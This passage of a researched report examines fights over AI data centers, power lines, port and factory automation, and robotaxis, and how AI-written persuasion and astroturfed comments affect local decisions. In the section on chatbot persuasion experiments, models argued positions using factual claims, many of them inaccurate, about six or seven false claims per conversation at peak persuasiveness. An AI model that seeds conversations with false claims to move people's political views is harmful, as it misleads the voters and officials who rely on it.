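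Opponents of the Maryland power line lost their legal challenge in 2026 and petitioned the US Supreme Court in November (Willis, 2026, *Opponents of controversial Maryland power line ask Supreme Court*). The court accepts very few such petitions. PSEG also needs approval from Maryland's utility commission, where opponents have a better chance.

Marylanders are also disputing who should pay for transmission lines. In June 2026 the state's ratepayer advocate complained to the federal energy regulator that PJM makes customers pay for data center lines that don't benefit them (Howland 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*). If the complaint succeeds, it would lower bills but would not change where the lines are built.

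A second PJM line, the MidAtlantic Resiliency Link, may be in more trouble. *West Virginia regulators reject delay in review of NextEra's MARL project* (Walton, 2026) reports doubts about whether the region needs it. At hearings in October, two of West Virginia's three utility commissioners questioned the need for the line, according to *PSC questions local property and rate impacts of grid expansion* (News and Sentinel, 2026). Their two votes would be enough to reject it. A line that crosses several states needs permission from each, so one state can hold up power meant for another.

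### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A company that can't wait for the grid can generate its own power. When xAI opened its Colossus data center in Memphis, it ran gas turbines there without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. The county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025. For its next data center, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state regulator told the company it didn't need a permit. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year.

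The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce pollution rules. The NAACP said xAI had installed at least 27 gas turbines in Mississippi, with a capacity of 495 MW, that could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and end it, citing national security. Judge Debra Brown let the government join on October 19 but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, seeking to establish that it has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

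On October 30 Brown also denied xAI's motion to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order against the pollution, but The Dispute Index records no such order by late October.

Penalties alone might not change xAI's behavior. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total would be about $1.2 billion a year. Leaving 495 MW of chips idle would cost about $330 million a month by the earlier calculation, so running the turbines would still save xAI money if it avoided four months of waiting. An order to switch off the turbines would slow the company far more.

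### Do the companies' promises remove the grievance?

In March 2026 seven technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, signed a pledge at the White House to protect households from the cost of powering data centers. Tran reports that they promised to pay in full for the new power plants and transmission they need, and to sign long contracts so that households don't pay if a project underperforms. Judging by the figures at the start of this section, the companies can easily afford this.

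But the pledge is not binding, and customers have no simple way to check it. It also doesn't fully deal with wholesale prices, which rise for everyone when demand grows faster than cheap supply, so a company could keep its promise and its neighbors' bills could still rise. In the Texas model, wholesale prices go up even though companies build about 35 GW of new power plants.

On-site generation does more to limit bill increases. Zhou and colleagues found that allowing new gas plants beside the data centers cut the increase for Texas households from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour. But the plants bring noise and pollution to the people next door, who have much more reason to organize than millions of households facing a small increase in their bills. In Southaven, xAI also faces a proposed class action over noise from its power plant (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims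 Are 'Flawed'*).

Restarted nuclear reactors avoid most of these objections. They add power without new smoke, and their neighbors have lived beside them for decades. Microsoft has a contract for Three Mile Island (835 MW), and Google signed one in October 2025 for Duane Arnold in Iowa (about 615 MW). Some antinuclear groups have fought the restart of Palisades in Michigan, but there have been no protests on the scale of those at Seabrook. But the United States has almost no other closed reactors in good enough condition to restart, and the Microsoft and Google reactors together would supply less than half of what OpenAI wants in Savannah. Technology companies have also bought power from reactors that never closed, which adds nothing to the supply and leaves less for other customers.

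### When opposition leads to more gas

Opposition to wind and solar farms makes gas more attractive, partly because renewable power needs so much land. Matching a one-gigawatt data center's yearly consumption takes roughly 4 GW of solar panels, which cover about 24,000 acres, while a gas plant with the same yearly output fits on about 100. The solar developer therefore has to satisfy many more neighbors and may also need a new power line.

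Blocking power lines has a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues find that if companies may build new gas plants only at existing power plant sites, supplying the Texas data centers costs $16.7 billion a year without new lines and $4.5 billion with them. If companies may also build gas plants beside the data centers, the cost is about $4.3 billion with or without new lines. In that case, opponents who stop a power line don't make the data centers much more expensive to supply.

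Opponents could slow AI this way only if they blocked on-site gas plants as well as power lines, or if gas plants became harder to build for other reasons. The turbine shortage is already making them harder to build. In the Texas model, a 25% rise in the cost of building gas plants beside the data centers is enough to make long power lines worthwhile again, and landowners and state commissions can refuse those lines.

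## Can similar coalitions slow robots and driverless vehicles?

A data center needs a site and a power line, and somebody can refuse either one. Robots seldom need new sites. A port can buy two automatic cranes, a factory can try a few machines on one line, and a taxi company can add driverless cars to existing streets. Opponents therefore rarely have a single permit to fight, and rely instead on labor contracts, operating licenses and safety rules. Union interests also differ, because data centers bring work to construction unions, while robots could take work away from drivers, dockworkers and car workers.

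### The dockworkers' contract

In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union on the US East and Gulf Coasts, broke off contract talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was letting trucks in and out automatically, without ILA workers. On October 1 about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike. After three days they suspended the strike in return for a 62% raise over six years, which would take the top hourly wage from $39 to $63. But the suspension depended on a deal over automation by January 15, Fortune (2025) reported.

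The two sides reached that deal a week before the deadline, and nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. It runs until September 30, 2030. Until then, employers may not open fully automated terminals or use equipment that works without any human interaction, and they must consult the union much earlier when buying new technology (Supply Chain Dive). They may introduce partial automation, but a source familiar with the talks told Fortune that they must hire new workers when they do.

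On automation, the union's main gains were the hiring requirement and the earlier consultation. The 2018 contract already banned full automation, and the settlement published by the employers' group, USMX (2025), keeps the 2018 terms wherever it does not change them. The Maritime Executive points out that the union had firmly refused even semi-automation, so by its own standard the union gave ground. Its president, Harold Daggett, therefore overstated the result when he said the contract gave "full protections against automation."

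Still, this is a strong veto point. One contract covers container ports from Boston to Texas, so a terminal operator can't escape it by moving down the coast. A strike stops the employers' income at once. The union also had an elite ally in Donald Trump, who came out against port automation in December 2024, shortly before he took office.

It is harder to say how much automation the contract has prevented. Fortune reports that port operators argue American ports are falling behind automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore. But the consulting firm McKinsey found in 2018 that automated ports had lower operating costs but also lower productivity than conventional ones. Some operators might therefore not have automated fully even if the contract had allowed it.

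The veto also expires in 2030, when the union will have to win the ban again and may prefer to give it up in return for compensation. West Coast dockworkers did something similar in 1960, when their union let employers bring in machines in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Shipping containers spread over the following years and the number of dockworkers fell, so the workers got a share of the gains but did not keep the old jobs for the next generation.

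### Hyundai's union and the Atlas robot

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group presented a new version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. The group plans to use about 25,000 of them in Hyundai and Kia factories, starting in Georgia in 2028. The union at Hyundai's South Korean plants responded that no robot would start work without the workers' agreement, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* (2026).

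The union then added "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" to its demands in the annual wage talks. It also asked for a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit. In June more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted to authorize a strike, as Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. A revised labor law had made such demands easier to press by allowing South Korean unions, since March 2026, to strike over business decisions that affect working conditions.

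Hyundai workers struck 15 times between mid-July and August 21, for 60 hours in total. The last strike was their first full-day walkout in ten years. The company lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales, according to industry sources cited in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

Under the settlement, workers gained much more in pay than in control over robots. They got a higher base wage, a large bonus and company shares. Hyundai promised to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028, to share information about new projects and to respond jointly with the union to changes in the industry. The company said both sides now considered robotics essential to its survival. None of the reported terms gives the union a veto over Atlas or guarantees that it won't replace anyone. Choi (2026) reported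 for the Korean news site inews24 that 61.55% of those who voted approved the deal, and that these supporters made up slightly less than half of the union's membership.

People disagree about how far this was a dispute over robots. Hyundai said the strikes concerned pay and conditions, and that the first Atlas robots would go only to its American plant (the Russian technology site iXBT, 2026). Choi also lists the main points of conflict as pay, bonuses, retirement and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, without mentioning robots. But Kwon and Hwang (2026), in the Korean business outlet Newsway, describe a compromise in which the two sides traded the pace of automation against job security. The June demands show that robots were a real issue, but the union seems to have put money first when it had to choose.

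Hyundai's expected savings suggest why it would not give up the robots. According to Carscoops, an Atlas costs $130,000 and Hyundai expects to earn that back within two years, which implies savings of at least $65,000 a year for each robot, or about $1.6 billion a year for 25,000 robots. If a fifth of the sales lost to the strikes would have been profit, the strikes cost Hyundai about $330 million, which the full fleet would save in less than three months. The 500 new workers would cost about $45 million a year if each costs $90,000, so concessions like these cost little compared with what Hyundai expects the robots to save.

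Hyundai can also start using its Atlas robots where the Korean union has no contract. Three weeks after the vote, it announced that its Atlas training center in Georgia was fully operational (Lee's *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, 2026). The union may have more influence when Atlas reaches the Korean factories, but by then Hyundai will know how well the robots work and will have less to lose from a strike in Korea.

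### Drivers' unions against robotaxis

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, provides most American robotaxi rides. Uber and Lyft drivers have no contract with Waymo, so they can't strike against it and have to persuade governments not to let it operate.

| Place | What was at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | A provision to legalize driverless ride services | The governor dropped it in spring 2026 |
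| New York | A proposal to allow robotaxis outside New York City | The governor withdrew it in February 2026 |
| Illinois | A pilot program | Stalled as of November 2026 |
| Minneapolis | A rule requiring a human monitor in every car | The mayor vetoed it, and the council failed to override him in October 2026 |
| California | Bills requiring human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks | The governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024 |

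Unions had their clearest success in Massachusetts. Governor Maura Healey's office had planned to include a provision permitting driverless cars in a bill meant to attract investment. It dropped the provision after her economic development secretary met labor leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the Boston Globe). Mark Fagan of Harvard told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc." Boston city councillors considered an ordinance in 2025 that would require a human safety operator in every robotaxi, but the city's rule matters less while the state has not authorized the service. In October 2026, drivers' unions rallied and testified against Waymo in neighboring Cambridge (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions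 rally against Waymo*).

New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars from August 2025, with a specialist behind the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial services elsewhere in the state, but taxi drivers and unions objected. She dropped the plan a month later because, her office said, it lacked support in the legislature. That left in place a state law requiring a person at the wheel. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars are already mapping Chicago while Illinois lawmakers weigh a pilot program and rideshare drivers warn of job losses.

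California had allowed driverless cars before drivers' unions organized against them. State agencies issue the permits, and in August 2023 one let Waymo and General Motors' Cruise run paid services around the clock in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. The truck bills that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed would not have covered robotaxis. On September 30, 2026, he did sign limits on the use of AI in patient care and in firing people, but unions got only part of what they wanted from him (CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, 2026).

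Drivers' unions have done best where robotaxis needed a new law, because the unions only had to block it. In California, the unions themselves needed new laws, which the governor could veto.

Cities can also keep robotaxis out by requiring a person in the car, as the Minneapolis City Council tried to do. If a monitor costs $20 an hour and the car gives two rides an hour, the rule adds $10 to each ride and removes most of the reason to build a driverless taxi. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the rule, and an override failed on a 7–5 vote, as CBS News reported in *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. The rule's backers plan another attempt, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

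Some of the opposition to driverless cars comes from Uber. In *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, Sellers (2026) argues that Uber allied with a union because it competes with Waymo. Uber's support gives the coalition more money but makes it less reliable, since Uber began offering Waymo rides in its app in two cities in 2025. The drivers will lose an ally if Uber gets enough robotaxis of its own.

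### What regulators did after accidents

The two most serious restrictions on robotaxis in California came from regulators reacting to incidents, not from union campaigns.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise halted its service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

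The DMV's action against Waymo was much narrower. On November 11, 2026, the agency barred the company's cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." Three had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. It then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, from San Francisco to Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

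KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Engineers can meet that demand, but a software update can't satisfy drivers who fear losing their jobs. The two kinds of opposition therefore lead to different outcomes, even when both groups talk about safety.

### Riders and the safety record

Waymo has grown quickly despite both. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than half a million by November 2026, and Paoletto counts 15 cities where it operates. It is still much smaller than Uber, which handled more than 200 million rides and deliveries a week worldwide in 2024.

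Waymo's main answer to safety objections is its crash record. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes crash data that outsiders can check, and the difference is too large for chance to explain. The record is much less informative about deaths, because one would expect only about three in that distance at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. It also provides little evidence about freeways, because most of the miles were on city streets and Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

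People seem to become more favorable to robotaxis after seeing them in service. In polls by GrowSF, a San Francisco advocacy group, support for robotaxis among the city's voters rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. Opinion on data centers, which bring their neighbors no comparable convenience, moved the other way. But San Francisco has many technology workers and doesn't represent the country well. And people in Boston have never had robotaxis and can still call an Uber, so they hardly notice what the unions have kept out.

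Europe's halt on GM crops is the closest historical match for Massachusetts and New York, because opponents in all these places needed only to prevent an approval before anyone depended on the product. The comparison is weaker where robotaxis already operate, since regular riders would miss Waymo, while shoppers never missed GM soy. The docks are more like a mine, because the employer can't move and loses money every day that work stops. Hyundai can move more easily, like a data center developer who builds in the next county.

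### What a fatal accident could change

Even a very safe robotaxi service will eventually kill someone. Suppose Waymo's cars drive 5 million miles a week, or 260 million a year. At the average death rate for human drivers, they would be involved in about three deaths a year. If the 82% reduction also held for deaths, that would fall to about one every two years. A fleet ten times as large would still be involved in five or six a year.

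Past accidents ended some companies' self-driving programs, but other companies kept developing the technology. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The state suspended Uber's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Waymo opened a commercial service in the Phoenix area nine months after Herzberg's death. It also kept expanding in San Francisco after Cruise's collapse.

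The next accident could do more damage to the industry because Waymo now provides most of the rides. Its cars also share software, so a fault in one may be present in all of them. That is why an order that applied only in California affected riders in Miami. Regulators could still let the cars return once Waymo had fixed the fault, as they may do on the freeways. The effect would probably last longest in states such as Massachusetts, New York and Illinois, where an accident would give legislators a reason to leave the law unchanged and few voters would lose a service they already use.

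## How could AI-written persuasion change these fights?

Opponents of data centers and robotaxis have to convince voters and officials, and so do the companies. A chatbot can now argue either side at almost no cost. Most research on AI persuasion is about whether chatbots can change people's minds. In a dispute over one site, their bigger effect may be to help residents write objections and companies send thousands of messages to a council.

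### How well chatbots persuade in experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models told to argue for a particular position. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the average conversation raised their agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

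The table shows what made the models more persuasive.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9–3.6 |
| A newer version of the same model (GPT-4o), with different training after the first stage | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts which one will persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
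| Ten times as much computing in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring propaganda to each voter, which many people worry AI will do, added very little to its persuasiveness. The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with factual claims, though many of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points. Those conversations averaged about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

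The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Models apparently make false claims because they run short of true ones when they have to produce more and more claims.

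Part of the effect lasted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

Elections are a harder test because voters already have firm opinions about the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who had favored the other candidate moved about 10 points. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. A summary of the paper reports that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.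 Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that AI could be more persuasive than these results show. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversations with AI had sizable effects on what people did, such as signing a petition, as well as on what they thought. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They competed in writing, where AI can produce facts faster than a person can type, so the result is weak evidence about how AI would compare with a debater speaking at a public hearing.

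### Why ordinary use is different

None of these experiments dealt with data centers, and all of them guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place. Most residents will never have one about a rezoning. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much this difference matters. It is the closest of these studies to AI policy because its topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, which people often propose as a response to job losses from AI.

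Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject fit the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
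|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages that named the policy | 54 words | 212 words |

Hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to try it. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Passing remarks also persuaded much less than long arguments. Even among users who saw at least one passing remark, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

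The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If about 40% of that effect lasted a month, as in the British experiments, it would shrink to roughly 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the effect of hidden persuasion.

Judging by the November 2026 ballot measures, AI-written persuasion might do little to change the outcome of a local vote. In the typical data center measure, 77% of voters took the restrictive side. Suppose a developer could move voters by 21 points with a conversation about its project. If every voter had that conversation, the restrictive side would still win with 56%. If one voter in twenty had it, the restrictive side's share would fall by about one point. Even in the closest of those votes, where the restrictive side got 60%, the developer would need to talk to almost half the electorate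 to win.

Developers could use AI to exchange text messages with residents, as political campaigns reportedly already do with voters, without waiting for residents to open a chatbot. But people can ignore text messages, especially from a company they distrust. A council that splits 3 to 2 is a more promising target than the electorate, because only one member has to change sides.

### Help for residents

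Before AI, a resident who wanted to object to a project effectively had to learn planning law or pay somebody who knew it. In Britain, a service called Objector now scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection and drafts a letter, for £45. A couple from Kent started it after spending hundreds of hours fighting a proposal near their home, The Guardian reported in November 2025. The same article quoted a planning lawyer who had seen AI-written objections citing court cases and past decisions that didn't exist.

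Such tools suit the English system, in which planners are supposed to weigh the planning reasons in letters rather than the number of letters. One accurate letter about flood risk may count for more than a thousand complaints that a building is ugly, so a tool that finds the right argument is more useful there than one that sends many copies.

A chatbot can also draft a request for public records. In Hermantown, Minnesota, an environmental group's request led the city to release emails showing that officials had known about a proposed data center for a year, Fortune (2026) reported in January. Residents without the help of a legal organization might need AI to write such a request, though this group didn't.

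Residents can also ask a chatbot to adapt another county's moratorium to their own county. Hundreds of local restrictions are already in force, so they have plenty to copy. But a text that works in one state may be illegal in another. Saline Township, Michigan, for example, was sued under a state law against completely excluding a land use. A volunteer may not know to ask about that law, and a chatbot may give a confident but wrong answer. There is little evidence yet of how often opponents of data centers use AI in any of these ways, or whether it has helped them win.

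### Twenty thousand emails to an air regulator

Companies can use the same technology to fake public support. Astroturfing, or making a paid or automated campaign look like spontaneous public opinion, is much older than AI. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded millions of fake comments supporting repeal, and one college student had submitted millions opposing it.

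In the best-known recent case, the board of Southern California's air regulator voted 7 to 5 in June 2025 against a plan to put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing it. The regulator usually gets fewer than half a dozen comments on an agenda item. The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

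When staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, only five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the message. This is alarming, but five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 emails were false. The true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and people who never wrote an email may be more likely to answer a question about it. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people. Twenty thousand emails would be a response rate of about 4%, which is plausible for a campaign that asks people to click a button.

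It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick sells a tool that writes varied letters, which look more like individual opinions than identical form letters do. The company did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

The emails may not have decided the vote either. People inside the agency thought the emails almost certainly influenced it, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances, and the consultant behind the campaign counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. Still, the vote was 7–5, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie.

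Advocates quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) say local officials in North Carolina also received disputed CiviClick messages about gas infrastructure. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the oil company funded a group fighting a San Francisco Bay Area rule on gas water heaters. The group claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay.

### What has happened in data center disputes

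The clearest evidence of manipulated comments about a data center comes from Project Jupiter, the campus in New Mexico that Oracle and OpenAI want to use. In June 2026, residents who had spoken to canvassers in Project Jupiter T-shirts said that their names had later appeared, without their consent, on letters supporting the project's air permit. Several elected officials made the same complaint, and the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, opened an investigation (Bowling (2026), *New Mexico AG to investigate ‘alleged fraudulent’ letters supporting Project Jupiter*).

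Torrez's office reviewed all 17,419 comments and reported in October that it could not treat many of them as a measure of public opinion (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*).

| Comments | Number | What investigators noticed |
|---|---|---|
| One form letter supporting the project | 10,000–10,600 | Most listed phone numbers from outside New Mexico |
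| Mostly opposed to the permit | About 4,700 | All came from 17 internet addresses |
| In the names of officials and organizations | 22 | All came from one computer, and several officials disowned them |

If these groups don't overlap and the state sets them all aside, only about one comment in seven will remain. But the patterns don't prove that the rest were fraudulent. Thousands of people can sincerely sign the same letter, and a campaign group that forwards its members' comments may send them all from one address. Torrez said he was making no claim about who was responsible or what they intended.

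Oracle said its side's website had passed on every comment it received, including hundreds against the project. The company also supported the investigation.

Nothing in Torrez's findings, as Bowling reports them, suggests that anyone used AI. Canvassers with a form letter can cause the same trouble without AI. But AI would make such letters harder to detect because it can word each one differently, and investigators found the 10,000 letters by noticing that they were identical.

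A smaller case in Lansing, Michigan, was a step in that direction. A local blogger examined the email records for a hearing on a data center proposed by Deep Green and concluded that all 12 letters of support had come through one advocacy platform (Rhinoceros' *Lansing* (2026)). The letters followed seven templates for different kinds of people, such as union members and small business owners. The signers may well have agreed with everything in the letters, but the council could not tell from them how strongly the signers felt.

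Foreign operators have used AI to support the opponents. In June 2026, OpenAI banned accounts, probably run from China, that had posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write posts blaming American data centers for higher electricity bills (OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026)). OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. Because OpenAI needs data centers, it has an obvious interest in linking opposition to China. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026), the campaign reached few people, and independent researchers consider the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin. The campaign also began after opposition was widespread, and it linked to accurate news stories about power prices.

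Some of the AI-made material against data centers seems to have no political purpose. 404 Media found Facebook pages full of AI-generated images attacking data centers, many with thousands of likes, and concluded that the pages' owners were probably after advertising money. On the other side, Tech Policy Press describes an apparently AI-generated news site that may have links to Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC. It also reports that the super PAC's affiliate, Build American AI, spent more than half a million dollars on ads to collect contact details for 500,000 to a million supporters, or roughly a dollar or less per name.

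### What a cheap message tells an official

Officials can tell that the sender of a letter cares partly because the letter took effort to write. They can no longer infer this if anyone can send a good letter in seconds.

Suppose a council member thinks a project has either 2,000 strong opponents in town or 200, and considers both equally likely. Writing a letter takes an evening, and one strong opponent in ten does it. The council will get 200 letters in the first case and 20 in the second, so the member can easily tell which is true.

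Suppose a campaign with the right software adds between 500 and 1,500 messages, with every number in that range equally likely. If the council receives 1,200 messages, the campaign may have added 1,000 to 200 real letters or 1,180 to 20 real ones. Both are equally likely, so the member can't tell from the total which happened. But if one in twenty strong opponents comes to the hearing, either 100 or 10 will be there, and the member can tell the difference again.

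If this argument is right, officials should start to ignore messages and rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as attendance, votes and verified identity. Opponents of data centers have done well on attendance and votes, so they would lose less than a company whose support consists mainly of messages.

But attendance is biased too. The political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer found that people who spoke at housing meetings in Massachusetts were older, more likely to own their homes and much more opposed to new housing than other residents. Companies can also pay people to attend, and AI can help either side find supporters and remind them to come. A secret ballot is the hardest of these signals to fake, but few projects are put to a public vote.

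### How officials treat mass comments

Experienced federal agencies seem to have discounted mass comments even before AI made them easier to produce. Steven Balla and colleagues found that the Environmental Protection Agency was less responsive to mass campaigns than to detailed technical comments. A federal agency has lawyers and staff to separate the two, and it knows that a court will judge its decision by the reasons it gives rather than the number of comments it received.

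Elected officials have more trouble telling AI-written messages from human ones. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. On three of six issues, legislators answered both kinds about equally often. On the other three, their reply rate was about four percentage points lower on average for the AI-written emails. The small gap suggests that most offices could not tell the difference even then, though a reply doesn't show that an email influenced a legislator's vote.

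Local and state bodies don't reliably discount comments they know are suspicious. Ohio's power siting board was poised to block a 94-megawatt solar farm because of local opposition, although dozens of the comments against it appeared to be fabricated (SEJ's *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?*). Real opponents also objected, so the board may have had other reasons. As in Southern California, doubts about the comments did not clearly reduce their influence.

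Officials in data center disputes can usually judge opposition by more than the messages they receive. In January 2026, Fortune reported on a mayor named Higdon whose emails, texts and calls ran "999 to one against" a project. The town's meetings were also overflowing, and Higdon expected every council member who supported the project to lose office. *Local Community Opposition to Data Centers Is Clear and Growing* (2026), a study of recorded local government meetings, finds that residents speak less favorably about data centers than officials do when discussing the same proposals, a difference that would be hard to explain by automated email.

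Regulators have begun to check identities, as the argument implies, but only after a scandal. In August, New Mexico's comment system began sending a message to any email address given with a comment, which helps people find out if someone has used their name (New Mexico Environment Department's *NMED bolsters public comment protections* (2026)). Southern California's air regulator is considering how to verify that commenters are human, according to Planning Magazine. Stricter checks would also put off some real people, including employees who fear their boss and immigrants wary of giving their details to the government.

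Some officials now use AI to read the comments as well. A consultant for the school district in Tucson, Arizona, used ChatGPT to summarize what residents thought about closing schools, which worried a board member (Blaser 2026, *TUSD consultant used AI to parse school closure feedback*). A summary saves time, but it can reduce an unusual and important objection to one line among many. Residents may also write their comments with AI, in which case a council could be reading an AI summary of AI-written text.

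### Polling residents who don't exist

Developers would like to know what a community thinks before they announce a project, but a real poll costs money and can reveal their plans. Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, tried asking simulated residents instead. They used census data to create 1,000 imaginary people for each county, with realistic combinations of traits such as age, income and education. They asked a language model to answer 13 questions about a 100-megawatt data center as each person would. A full run with three models cost $36.

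They tested two places that already have data centers, Taylor County in Texas and Loudoun County in Virginia.

| | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated residents of Taylor County | 44% | 2% | 54% |
| Simulated residents of Loudoun County | 10% | 15% | About 75% |
| Heatmap's national poll of real voters, August 2025 | 44% | 42% | 14% |

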